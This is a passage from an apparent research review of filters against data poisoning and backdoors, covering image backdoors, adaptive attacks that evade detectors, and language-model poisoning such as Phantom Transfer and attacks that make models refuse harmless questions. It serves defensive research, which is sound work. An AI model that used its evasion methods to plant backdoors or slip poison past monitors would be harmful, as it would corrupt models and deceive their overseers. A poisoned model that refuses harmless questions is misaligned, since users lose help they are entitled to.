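According to Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, these attacks normally alter the entire training set and push accuracy almost down to random guessing. With a smaller share of altered images, the damage depends on the attack. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, mixed altered and clean images from CIFAR-10 and tried to pick out the altered ones. Their filter relies on the fact that a model learns the added patterns faster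 than it learns to recognise objects:

1. Train a model briefly on a random half of the data.
2. Test it on the other half. The images it already classifies correctly are probably altered.
3. Move the images it gets wrong into a second set of classes, so that later models learn to treat clean images differently.
4. Repeat until few images change sides, with one round in between to recover altered images that the filter moved by mistake.

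When 60% of the images were altered, the filter caught 93% to 98% of them for four of the five attacks and about 2% for the fifth. When only 20% were altered, its recall ranged from about 2% to just under 60%. (These recalls are calculated from the published accuracy and error rates, which agree only if the error rates are shares of the flagged and unflagged images, although Yu and colleagues define them differently.)

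Yu and colleagues then trained models on the data. They kept the flagged images but first "purified" them, using an image generator to remove the added patterns. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar experiment with a different purification method, applied to the whole dataset. The table combines the two experiments. Its middle rows are averages over the five attacks that Yu and colleagues tested, and its last row is an average over eight attacks from the other experiment.

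| Share of images altered | Accuracy with no defence | Accuracy after purification | Images purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 93.3% | All |
| 60% | 91.8% | 92.2% | Flagged |
| 80% | 87.5% | 90.6% | Flagged |
| 100% | 15.7% | 90.0% | All |

Accuracy fell as the share of poisoned images grew, but it collapsed only when no clean images were left. With 60% of the images poisoned, the model trained without a filter lost only about three percentage points of accuracy, because it could still learn from the 20,000 clean images. The filter worked well against most of the attacks at that level, but using it improved accuracy by just 0.4 points. At 80%, it improved accuracy by 3.1 points.

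Other attacks do more harm when altered images are mixed with clean ones. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that replacing half of the training images with altered ones reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 69.7%. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.2%, which is what a perfect filter would achieve. Such a filter would recover 21.5 of the 25.4 points lost. It could not recover the other 3.9 points by deleting images, because they were lost from having half as much data.

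If every image is altered, a filter has no clean images to keep. The defender has to repair the images, as in the last row of the table, or find other data. To recognise this situation, Zhu and colleagues train a very simple network on the dataset and suspect poisoning if it fits more than about 70% of the examples. The added patterns are much easier to learn than real objects, and a linear model fits only 47% of clean CIFAR-10. The test applies to a whole dataset and can't identify individual altered images.

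### What a sound test needs

To find out whether a filter protects a model, researchers have to train a model on the data that the filter leaves. Counting the poisoned examples that remain isn't enough, because they may not be typical. Shan and colleagues found that the poisoned photographs their system missed contributed far less to the attack than randomly chosen poisoned photographs did. Another filter could miss the more effective ones.

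The result would also be much easier to interpret if it were compared with results from three more models, trained in the same way on different versions of the dataset.

| Version of the dataset | What the trained model shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | How well the attack works without a defence |
| As many examples removed at random as the filter removed | How much comes from simply having less data |
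| All the poison removed and nothing else | The best result that deletion could achieve |

Random removal is an important control when testing a filter against attacks that depend on the number of poisoned examples. Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned documents and the attacker inserted 300. A filter that deletes a random fifth of the data would leave about 240 of them and stop the attack, so without the control it would look effective even though it cannot detect poison.

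In the first comparison by Han and colleagues, the attack succeeded equally often against the models trained with EPIC and SAGE, although EPIC removed only 60 of the 500 poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 200. Training a model after random removal would help to show whether EPIC protected its model by choosing the right images or in some other way. Han and colleagues also cite a test by Zeng and colleagues in which several of five criteria for finding clean data did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

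The perfect filter in the last row of the table shows how much better detection could improve the trained model at most. If it barely improves on having no defense, as may be the case when 60% of the images are unlearnable, higher recall won't help much. If it helps a great deal and the real filter doesn't, the real filter's detection errors explain the difference.

Accuracy has to be measured on test data known to be clean. A developer who tests on a held-out part of a suspect dataset can get a badly misleading result. Zhu and colleagues trained models on five kinds of unlearnable images, and every model scored at least 99.9% on held-out images with the same alterations but between 10% and 15% on clean images.

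Researchers should also report accuracy separately for each class, language or subject. They should run the filter on an unpoisoned dataset too, because most of the data that a cautious developer screens may contain no poison. In the purification experiment, treating clean images reduced accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

Each comparison needs many trials, because an attack that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of almost 14% (the upper bound at 95% confidence). Lowering that bound to 3% would take about 100 trials without a success. In targeted poisoning, each trial requires a new poisoned dataset and usually a new model.

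Few researchers could afford to run these tests on large language models, but they can run them on small ones. Souly and colleagues found similar results across model sizes, which gives some reason to trust tests on small models for simple backdoors. Researchers should still test the filter itself on the full dataset, or on a sample large enough to estimate its false positive rate.

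## Attackers who adapt to the filter

Most of the filters described so far were tested on attacks that were not designed to evade them. Such an attack can still get through if it happens to differ from those the filter learned to recognise. Attackers who expect a filter and design their poison to get past it are harder to stop.

The frequency detector's 6% recall on WaNet was a chance failure, because Qi and colleagues used a standard attack that they had not adapted to the detector. A defender can estimate how often such failures will happen by testing her filter on attacks left out of its training. Those tests are much less useful for predicting deliberate evasion, because an attacker who adapts to the filter looks for the kind of poison it detects worst and uses only that kind.

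### The attacker's problem

Suppose the attacker can insert up to m examples. A filter f scores every example, and the defender removes those that score t or more. The attacker wants the set of poison P that solves

maximise H(C ∪ {x in P : f(x) < t}), with |P| ≤ m

Here C is the clean data that the filter keeps, and H is the harm from training a model on the data in the outer brackets. The filter removes any poison that scores t or more, so the attacker looks for the most harmful examples that score below t.

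These examples can be much weaker than ordinary poison and still be worth using. Suppose the filter has recall r on ordinary poison and r′ on adapted poison, and each adapted example has a fraction s of the usual strength. If the effects of the examples simply add up, adapting pays when

s(1 − r′) > 1 − r

If a filter catches 95% of ordinary poison and none of the adapted poison, an attacker gains by adapting as long as each example keeps more than 5% of its strength. If an attack needs 250 ordinary examples to work, inserting 1,000 of them fails because only 50 get through. Inserting 1,000 adapted examples at a quarter of the strength succeeds because they all get through and together have the effect of 250 ordinary ones. The effects of real poisoned examples probably don't add up this neatly, but a filter that does very well against ordinary poison gives attackers a strong reason to adapt.

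### What the attacker knows

How well an attacker can solve this problem depends on how much they know about the filter.

| What the attacker knows | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the filter | Making poison resemble clean data in general |
| The method | Building a similar filter and trying poison on it |
| The filter's weights | Computing what the filter computes for any example |
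| The weights and the verified set | Predicting every decision of a filter such as SAGE |

An attacker who has an ordinary classifier's weights can predict every score. SAGE also compares each image with the verified examples, so an attacker who has only its weights can compute similarities but not the final score.

Researchers publish their filtering methods, so defenders usually have to assume that attackers know them. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers know all public defences, and its hardest tests give the attacker complete knowledge of the paper's own filter.

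### A trigger without the telltale signal

Zeng and colleagues attacked their own frequency detector in 2021. The detector detects the abrupt changes in brightness that most triggers add to an image, so they designed a smooth trigger that lacks them. With a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time. The model's accuracy on clean images was 84.5%, compared with 85.5% without poison, so the attacker lost little by smoothing the trigger. Cruder smooth triggers had an average success rate of 75.5% and a clean accuracy of 76.3%.

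The smooth trigger also defeated Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which examines finished models. The detector's AUC was 7.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it nearly always rated the backdoored models as less suspicious than the clean ones. Adding smooth triggers to its training raised the AUC to 69.4%.

Zeng and colleagues then tried two ways of retraining the frequency detector. After training on crudely smoothed patterns, it recognised those patterns with 95.7% accuracy but still missed other crude ones and the carefully designed trigger. Training on the carefully designed trigger worked better. The detector classified images with and without that trigger with 82.5% accuracy, and it caught an average of 89.4% of images with crude smooth triggers absent from its training data. The researchers explain that images with the designed trigger lay closest to clean images in the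 detector's internal representation, so a boundary that separates these two groups tends to separate the easier cases as well.

Retraining the detector restored only part of its original performance. The attack still succeeded 19.7% of the time when the detector screened inputs after deployment, and 18.0% when it also screened the training data. The retrained detector's recall on deployment inputs was therefore probably about 80%. If half of the test images were clean, as in the detector's other tests, its accuracy of 82.5% would imply a false positive rate of about 15%, compared with about 2% for the original detector on CIFAR-10. The researchers also retrained the detector on the same trigger they tested it on, which a real defender would have to discover first.

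### Poison that does not stand apart

Filters that look for unusual examples have the same weakness. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested degradation poisoning against filters that score examples by their nearest neighbours, by their training loss or by singular-value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which data vary. Many older attacks, designed without defences in mind, failed against these filters, but three new attacks got past them. Adding 3% poison raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

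These attacks kept poisoned examples close to clean data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduced EPIC, explains that such filters assume poison lies far from clean data, an assumption that attackers can violate. A defender who had tested her filter only on the older attacks would have concluded that it worked.

Other defences assume that poison forms a separate group in a network's internal representations. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019), Tan and Shokri trained backdoored models to make their representations of triggered and clean inputs as hard to tell apart as possible, so clustering defences had no separate group to find. Because their attacker controls the training as well as the data, the result applies to a customer who outsources training, as in the traffic-sign attack, but not to a defender who trains the model herself.

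*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that many existing attacks cause poisoned examples to form a separate group in a model's latent representations. The paper then introduced attacks that suppress this separation by poisoning the data alone, and defences that rely on the separation performed poorly against them. Some of the same researchers developed Confusion Training to avoid relying on the separation.

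Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, removed the fixed visible pattern, another common signal. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, even when the poisoned examples had correct labels, and evaded Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse. It lowered the model's ordinary performance by about 2%.

Khaddaj and colleagues note in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that an attacker who knows the type of defence can try to violate its assumptions. Against a learned filter, the attacker would make the hidden poison unlike the labelled poison that the filter was trained on. SAGE uses a feature extractor trained on separate data, so the attacker cannot influence the extractor but still chooses the images that it processes.

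### TraceGuard against attackers who know it

Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard for datasets of images paired with text and tested it against adaptive attackers. It combines several signals but does not learn from labelled poison. The developers reason that a filter should look for properties that an attack needs to work. A small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples reinforce one another, so they should have something in common, such as a repeated phrase or an unusual pairing of pictures and words.

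One of TraceGuard's six features measures whether an example's text fits its image's neighbours:

support(i) = (1/k) Σ textᵢ · textⱼ

The sum runs over the k = 10 examples whose images are most similar to image i, and textᵢ · textⱼ is the cosine similarity between the representations of texts i and j. If a picture of a dog has a caption about cats, the most similar pictures will mostly have captions about dogs, so the support is low. The other features include how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit better.

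TraceGuard turns these features into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in the top 10%. It then looks for a group of examples with high counts, refines the group using shared phrases or sharp drops in a feature, and removes it. Across 19 attacks, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and removed 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 cases, the attack then succeeded at most 1% of the time. One attack, ToxicTextCLIP, still worked without being adapted to the filter. TraceGuard removed 91% of its poison, but the attack's success rate went from 93% to 94%.

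Li and colleagues then adapted three attacks by suppressing the repetition in the text, the mismatch between image and text neighbours, or both. BadCLIP++ and Text-Guided Backdoor (TGB) are backdoors, while MP-Nav teaches a model to confuse one concept with another. Where the researchers tried several versions of an attack, the table gives the range of averages across those versions.

| Attack | Signal suppressed | ASR without filter | Poison caught | ASR after filtering |
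|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87% | 100% | 4% |
| | Repetition | 86–87% | 100% | 4–9% |
| | Mismatch | 9% | 99.7% | 9% |
| | Both | 3–9% | 1–99.7% | 10–11% |
| MP-Nav | None | 94% | 100% | 1% |
| | Repetition | 95% | 100% | 1% |
| | Mismatch | 4% | 75% | 1% |
| | Both | 2–4% | 75–80% | 1% |
| TGB | None | 26% | 100% | 2% |
| | Repetition | 12–34% | 13–29% | 14–29% |
| | Mismatch | 15% | 17% | 21% |
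| | Both | 17–19% | 13–29% | 12–30% |

The BadCLIP++ results support the idea behind TraceGuard. Suppressing one signal barely affected recall, while suppressing both cut it to 1% in two of the three versions, but the attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a filter. Li and colleagues caution that other successful adaptations might not weaken the attack. They altered the images with a short automated search, and an attacker who searched longer might find versions that remain more effective.

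An attacker can hide most of TGB's poison from TraceGuard. In the version with the lowest recall, the filter caught only 13% of it. Without a filter, that version of the attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 26% for the original. These success rates are too noisy to show how much strength the attacker gives up to evade the filter. They varied widely between the three training runs, and the original attack also averaged 34% in another of the researchers' experiments.

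TraceGuard's recall can also fall to zero without an adaptive attacker. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, the filter caught none of it at all four rates they tested between zero and 5%. In their main test, however, it caught all of the poison, which made up only about 0.3% of the data (calculated from the published removal rates). The two tests used different samples of data, so the clean examples around the poison may matter as much as the amount of poison.

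### Six defences against mislabelled malware

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows nothing about the downstream model or its defences. Developers often use antivirus programs to label training files for malware detectors. The attacker slightly alters files so that antivirus programs mislabel them, but the files look almost unchanged to a detector that learns from many features at once. This suppresses the unusual content that most filters look for and leaves only a wrong label.

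The researchers chose 60 target files, half of them malicious, and inserted 100 poisoned files for each. Together, the poisoned files made up about 3.7% of the training data. The researchers then trained eight kinds of detector and counted how often they misclassified the target files.

| Source of labels | ASR without defence | ASR with each of six defences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | 98% | 89–93% |
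| 13 antivirus programs combined | 92% | 82–87% |

Five of the defences removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. This was more than the share of poison, so an accurate ranking could have removed nearly all the poison. The sixth, DPA, divides the training data into five parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. One poisoned file can change at most one vote, so overturning a unanimous decision takes at least three poisoned files. DPA can therefore guarantee protection against at most two, but this attacker inserted 100 per target.

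These failures are chance mismatches between the poison and the defences, because the attacker did not adapt the poison to any of the six. None of the defences learned from labelled poison, so the results don't show how a learned filter would have done. One verified poisoned file might help find the others for the same target, since they are all variants of one file, but it would probably help much less with the other 59 targets. Yang and colleagues recommend that dataset builders search for near-copies, record where files came from, and check files whose labels are disputed or change suddenly.

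The attack worked only partly on the real labelling service VirusTotal. Thirty altered harmless files went from no detections to an average of 26, enough for many dataset builders to label them as malware. Thirty altered malicious files went from an average of 52 detections to 29, so they would not have passed as harmless.

### The advantage of moving last

A defender who trains a filter can reasonably argue that it will be hard to evade. The attacker has to insert the poison before the defender builds the filter, and the defender can keep the filter secret so that the attacker cannot test poison against it. An attacker who prepares for every possible filter may have to weaken the poison until it no longer works.

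Game theory gives some support to this argument. Let V(P, f) be the defender's total loss from poison P and filter f, including the clean data she discards. Then

max_P min_f V(P, f) ≤ min_f max_P V(P, f)

A defender who picks the best filter after the attacker has committed to some poison never does worse than one who commits to a filter first and faces an attacker who adapts to it. However, this assumes that the defender who moves second knows which examples are poison, in which case she could delete them. In practice, the poison is hidden in her dataset, and she has perhaps a few verified examples. Her advantage from moving second depends on how much these examples reveal about the rest.

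The assumption that the attacker moves first holds when a developer collects a dataset once. It is weaker for systems that keep learning, such as Gmail's spam filter, because attackers can see what got through and try again. A developer who improves her filter after an attack also protects only the models she has not yet trained.

Han and colleagues argue that secrecy helps protect SAGE. An attacker without the weights of its extractor cannot compute its similarities directly, and even an attacker with the weights does not know which examples the defender will verify. But the extractor uses a standard network and a public dataset, and Han and colleagues trained it in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so an attacker could build a similar one. Nobody has tested whether poison that evades such a copy would also evade the original. There is some reason to expect that it would, because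 the Gradient Matching attacker in the SAGE experiments usually succeeded while knowing the downstream model's design and training procedure but not its weights.

Keeping the verified set secret protects the defender less than it seems to, because the attacker makes the poisons and can vary them. Any two verified poisons will help the defender find the rest if all the poisons are alike, but not if they are varied enough. For example, if 500 poisons fall into ten equal groups and SAGE recognises only groups that contain a verified poison, two verified poisons expose at most 100 of the 500, even if the verified set stays secret.

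Han and colleagues acknowledge this threat but expect varied poison to be less effective per example, and the argument still depends on that expectation. The evidence is mixed. BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav lost nearly all their strength when Li and colleagues suppressed the mismatch between images and text, but Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger, which avoids abrupt changes in brightness, lost almost none. The reason may be that some attacks need the signal the filter detects and others don't. Abrupt changes in brightness are a by-product of the usual ways of adding a trigger, so an attacker can do without them. Attackers would find it harder to do without poisoned examples that reinforce one another. The signal that a classifier learns from labelled poison may well be a by-product too.

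The argument that moving last favors the defender is strongest when she trains the filter on poison from the same attack, that poison is uniform, and the filter has learned a signal the attack depends on. She can influence only the third condition and usually can't check whether any of them holds.

### Making evasion harder

A defender can retrain her filter whenever she learns of a new attack. The smooth-trigger experiment suggests that she should use the hardest-to-detect poison she can find, because training on the designed trigger helped the filter detect crude ones but not the other way round. To find such poison before an attacker uses it, she must repeatedly try to evade her own filter and retrain it. Zeng and colleagues stopped after one round, so it is unclear whether more rounds would leave attackers with only weak poison.

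Combining signals can force an attacker to suppress several at once, as the BadCLIP++ results show, but how the signals are combined matters. Against five attacks not adapted to the filter, TraceGuard left an attack success rate of at most 3.2%. When Li and colleagues averaged the six features into one ranking and removed the same amount of data, the rate was between 24% and 100%, because averaging diluted a strong sign in one feature with weak signs in the others.

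Each added signal can also cause the filter to mistake clean examples for poisoned ones. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from datasets with no poison, and 20% from a clean mixture of several sources, including 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. A defender who adds signals to stop adaptive attackers may therefore lose much of one kind of data even when nobody is attacking.

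Researchers can test filters more strictly by holding out whole families of attacks, grouped by the signal they leave. They would train the filter on all families but one, test it on the remaining family, and repeat this for every family. The worst result matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose which family to use. Holding out individual attacks is a weaker test, since a similar attack may remain in the filter's training data.

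Even a strict test on triggers absent from a filter's training data measures only how well the filter handles differences that arise by chance. The frequency detector did well on such triggers, but the smooth trigger still removed the signal the detector relied on. To measure evasion, someone who knows the filter has to attack it and report how often the adapted attack succeeds with and without the filter. Without those success rates, a recall of 1% could mean that the filter failed disastrously or, as with BadCLIP++, that the attack had already become too weak to matter. Han and colleagues leave such tests of SAGE to future work, so its published results apply only to attackers who don't adapt to it.

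## Poison that no single example reveals

A learned filter scores each example separately, so it can remove a poisoned example only if something in that example gives it away. Some poison may be hard to filter even when the attacker doesn't know about the filter. The example may contain a visible feature that also occurs in clean data, such as a cat wearing a hat. Or it may differ from a clean example so slightly that nobody could tell them apart, although thousands of such examples together change the model. Labelled poison should help with the hat, because the filter can learn which feature to look for, but it may help much less when the difference is slight.

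### Backdoors that look like natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al.) starts from robust statistics, which studies how to draw conclusions from partly corrupted data. In the usual setting, a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. Statisticians can guarantee results because they make assumptions about the clean data, for instance that extreme values are as rare as in a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so a defender can't calculate which images are too improbable to be clean.

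Two experiments on ImageNet illustrate the problem. In one, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. In the other, the researchers did not change the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph was enough to make a model predict "tennis ball". An attacker could therefore use the ball as a trigger without poisoning any training data.

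The argument has three premises:

1. A backdoor trigger is a feature that the model has learned to associate with a class.
2. Clean data contains features that affect the model in the same way.
3. Nothing in the data itself records which features an attacker added.

A detector must therefore assume something about the clean data or about the attack, whether it examines a whole dataset or scores one example at a time.

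The third premise is open to challenge because Khaddaj and colleagues support it with examples instead of a proof. The examples show only that an attacker can choose a natural-looking trigger, and many attackers in the literature don't. Even the hats may be detectable, since a defender who knew how often cats wear hats in photographs would notice the excess. However, that knowledge is an assumption about clean data, which is what Khaddaj and colleagues argue she needs. Their argument therefore rules out a detector that works without assumptions, but not one whose assumptions usually hold.

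A defender might also reply that if a hat lets anyone steer the model, she may want to remove those pictures no matter who put the hats there. That is reasonable for a rare feature, because she would lose only a few genuine photographs of cats in hats, but for the tennis ball she would have to delete the entire class.

Labelled examples of poison provide the kind of assumption the argument requires. From a few pictures of cats with hats pasted on, verified as poisoned, a filter would learn that hats are a sign of poison, which it could not have learned from the unlabelled dataset.

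Khaddaj and colleagues also identify what other defences assume. Some assume the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is a hat. Inverse Self-Paced Learning assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones, but clean-label poison can. Methods that guarantee protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples assume that a model can do well using only features that many examples share. Real models also need features that appear in just a few examples, so these methods can tolerate little poison before accuracy suffers.

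### Betting on the strongest feature

The detector in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* rests on an assumption of its own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The output here is a measure of how confidently the model predicts the label given in the dataset. The strength of the feature is

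s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature, because one more photograph of it makes the model much better on that breed, while sky is a weak one. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature shared by the same number of examples. They argue that an effective backdoor must raise g from a low value with no poison to a high value with all of it, so g must rise steeply somewhere. They add that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature instead.

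That last point is weaker than it looks, because an attacker doesn't need the best possible trigger. A defender who deletes a natural feature that is stronger than the trigger loses useful data and still has the backdoor.

Strength is a property of a group of examples, and measuring it takes many training runs. For each experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 small models, most of them on random halves of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training image contributes to a model's output on every other training image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another and removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups (20% in one experiment). In eight backdoor experiments, undefended models classified 11% to 76% of triggered images correctly. Models trained after filtering classified 83% to 85% correctly, but their accuracy on clean images was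 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points lower. Inverse Self-Paced Learning scored higher on both measures in six of the eight experiments, so the strongest-feature assumption isn't the only one that works against these attacks.

The assumption failed in one experiment where 5% of the data was poisoned. Models trained on half of the dataset saw enough poison to learn the backdoor fully, so one more poisoned image changed nothing and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Even with the true poison known, estimated strength separated it from clean images with an AUC of only 61%. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUC to 99%. A defender who doesn't know how much of her data is poisoned would need to try several subset sizes.

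### A classifier trained on the actual poison

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a learned filter on poison with no easily recognised mark. Their attack makes a fine-tuned language model favour a chosen person, country or religion by training it on questions and answers that appear to teach only brevity. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom.

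To measure the attack, the researchers asked each model about 50 questions, such as which country or president it likes best, and counted the answers that named the target. The attack success rate averaged 51% over 32 training runs, compared with 0.25% for models trained on equally brief answers without the poison.

The strongest test of a learned filter used what the researchers call an oracle, a defence with knowledge that no real defender would have. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, on labelled examples of the exact attacks it would face. It had to sort examples into five classes (clean data and the poison for each of the four targets), so guessing would score 20%. An appendix reports 40% accuracy on held-out examples after training on data with 12,000 examples per class, while the main text reports about 30% and 2,000 examples per target.

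The filter deleted every example that the classifier did not label "clean". The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on the remaining examples. In the table, F1 measures how well the classifier recognised each target's poison.

| Target | F1 | Examples left | ASR, no defence | ASR, 10% removed at random | ASR after the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 0.26 | 11,965 | 66% | 66% | 34% |
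| Reagan | 0.35 | 7,549 | 76% | 78% | 56% |
| Stalin | 0.60 | 9,346 | 65% | 59% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 0.42 | 4,266 | 46% | 36% | 36% |

The filter stopped only the Stalin attack, whose poison the classifier recognised best. The attack probably didn't fail for lack of poisoned examples, because more Stalin examples survived the filter than Reagan or UK examples, and those two attacks still worked. The classifier may have removed the Stalin examples that mattered most.

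For the other targets, better recognition of the poison didn't consistently mean better protection. The classifier was worst at recognising the Catholicism poison, yet that attack's success rate fell by 32 percentage points, while the UK rate fell by only 10. With about 50 questions per test, each rate has a standard error of up to seven points, so the UK result could be chance. Deleting a random tenth of the UK examples had the same effect.

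### How far the classifier test goes

Draganov and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot filter out this poison even if she knows exactly how the attacker placed it. The classifier test supports a narrower claim, partly because the main datasets were entirely poisoned, so no filter could lower the fraction of poison.

This matters because the attack's success depends on the fraction of examples that are poisoned. In a separate experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. A good filter could therefore weaken the attack in a mixture, but this classifier probably wouldn't help much. If it removed 80% of the poisoned examples and 70% of the clean ones, a dataset that was half poisoned would still be 40% poisoned.

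The researchers ran one attack on a mixture, a backdoor version with 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. It survived both an LLM judge that had a full description of the attack and a second model's paraphrase of every answer. That is evidence against those two defences on mixed data, but they did not test the classifier on this mixture.

The random control is also too mild for a fair comparison, because it removed only 10% of the examples and the classifier may have removed most of them. A classifier that guessed evenly among the five classes would delete 80% of its examples, since only one class is "clean". Without a control that deletes as many examples as the classifier did, it is unclear how much the result depended on which examples the classifier deleted.

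A filter has to separate clean data from all the poison together, so accuracy across five classes isn't quite the right measure of it either. If it mistakes Reagan poison for UK poison, it still deletes the example. The evidence that the classifier can separate clean data from poison is not encouraging. Its F1 for the clean class was 0.38, while labelling every example "clean" would have scored 0.33 on a balanced test set.

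No classifier could separate the poisoned examples from clean ones perfectly, because some poisoned answers are the same as those a clean model would give. One, for example, gives the capital of Spain as Madrid. More labels or a larger classifier would not help with such examples, though the examples may do little harm. The attack works better when the questions leave room for choice. In the experiment on mixtures, 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended prompts produced a success rate above 50%, while the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts produced one below 20%. A filter could therefore miss most of the poisoned examples and still remove the ones that contribute most to the attack.

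A larger classifier might also find differences that a 4-billion-parameter model missed. The 40% accuracy shows that at least some of the signal is detectable in single examples, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how much.

### Poison that an LLM judge can catch

In the same experiments, a judge caught some attacks completely. Draganov and colleagues used judges built on OpenAI models and varied how much information the judges had. In the basic version, the judge looked through a sample of the data for suspicious themes and then searched for those themes. In the oracle version, it received a description of the attack.

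| Poison | What the judge knew | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | No details | 100% | 6% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | The attack | 100% | 0.07% |
| Dataset about Israeli dishes | The attack | 100% | 0% |
| Two attacks that hide meaning in ordinary quiz answers | The attack and its code | 100% | 0% |
| Phantom Transfer | No details | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
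| Phantom Transfer | The attack | 1.4–5.8% | not reported |

The quiz answers come from reconstructions of attacks that Davies and colleagues designed to defeat monitors that look at one example at a time. Each answer looks harmless by itself. When the judge had the code, it removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones, so examples that look harmless can still be identified. But a defender would rarely have the code, so this result is weak evidence of how well she would do in practice.

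Phantom Transfer has no code to provide. The basic judge flagged a smaller share of its poisoned data than of a clean dataset. The oracle judge mostly flagged examples with some connection to the target's subject, such as answers with British phrasing.

These low rates partly reflect how the researchers selected the data. They had already discarded every example in which the same judge model detected a liking for the target, so what remained was poison that this model tends to miss. The classifier played no part in that selection, so its results are the fairer test. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

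### Two warnings about unremarkable poison

The mathematics dataset in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, which is about 2% poison, is closer to what a developer would face. The attack makes a model more likely to repeat other people's training questions. In one test, the share of questions that the researchers could extract almost word for word from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

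Five of the ten filter set-ups found none of the poison. The best, an anomaly detector called CVDD applied only to the responses, caught 39% of it, and 37% of what it flagged was poison. The same detector found none when applied only to the instructions. An LLM judge caught 4%, and less than 2% of what it flagged was poison. It checked whether each example was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy, and the poisoned exercises had few faults of these kinds.

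None of the ten detectors was trained on labelled poison. Many of the poisoned requests share a fixed wording, so a classifier trained on a few verified ones might have easily found the rest. The experiment shows that this poison registers as normal on detectors of anomalies and bad content, but it doesn't show that no single example reveals the poison. The researchers also didn't fine-tune a model on the filtered data, so it is unclear whether removing 39% of the poison would have reduced the leak.

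Training loss also failed as a signal in a test by Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025). *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* describes their attack, which teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, then removed the half with the highest loss, on the theory that a model learns ordinary tasks faster than poison. This removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would have, so the poisoned share of the data rose slightly, from 1% to 1.04%.

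Al Mamun and colleagues suspect that the model learned the refusals easily because its earlier safety training had already taught it to refuse. Even on its own, an example in which the model declines to answer a harmless question about men is odd, and a judge asked to look for unjustified refusals might well spot it. A classifier trained on labelled refusals might also spot it, provided that its clean class included justified refusals.

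Of the attacks in these three papers, only Phantom Transfer is tested against a filter trained on labelled examples of its own poison. That test is the best evidence that a filter trained on such labels can fail, but it is a single experiment with four targets.

### Comparing examples with one another

A difference too slight to identify one poisoned example can still be obvious across a dataset. Suppose a classifier flags 6% of poisoned examples and 5% of clean ones. A flag on one example is therefore very weak evidence of poison. But 10,000 clean examples would produce about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the 600 flags from a fully poisoned set of that size would be far outside the normal range. A defender who knew the normal flag rate for that kind of data could confidently reject the whole set without knowing which examples were harmful.

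Other methods compare the examples directly and try to pick out the poisoned ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, built one for text backdoors whose poisoned responses all contain the same malicious sentence. Their method, RFTC, works in four steps:

1. Have a small trusted model produce its own response to every input.
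2. Split the response in the dataset into sentences, and calculate for each sentence the share of its two-word sequences that also appear in the trusted response. If the lowest share is below a threshold, mark the example as suspicious.
3. Sort the suspicious responses into clusters by the words they contain, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection.
4. Keep the most scattered cluster as clean, and delete the others.

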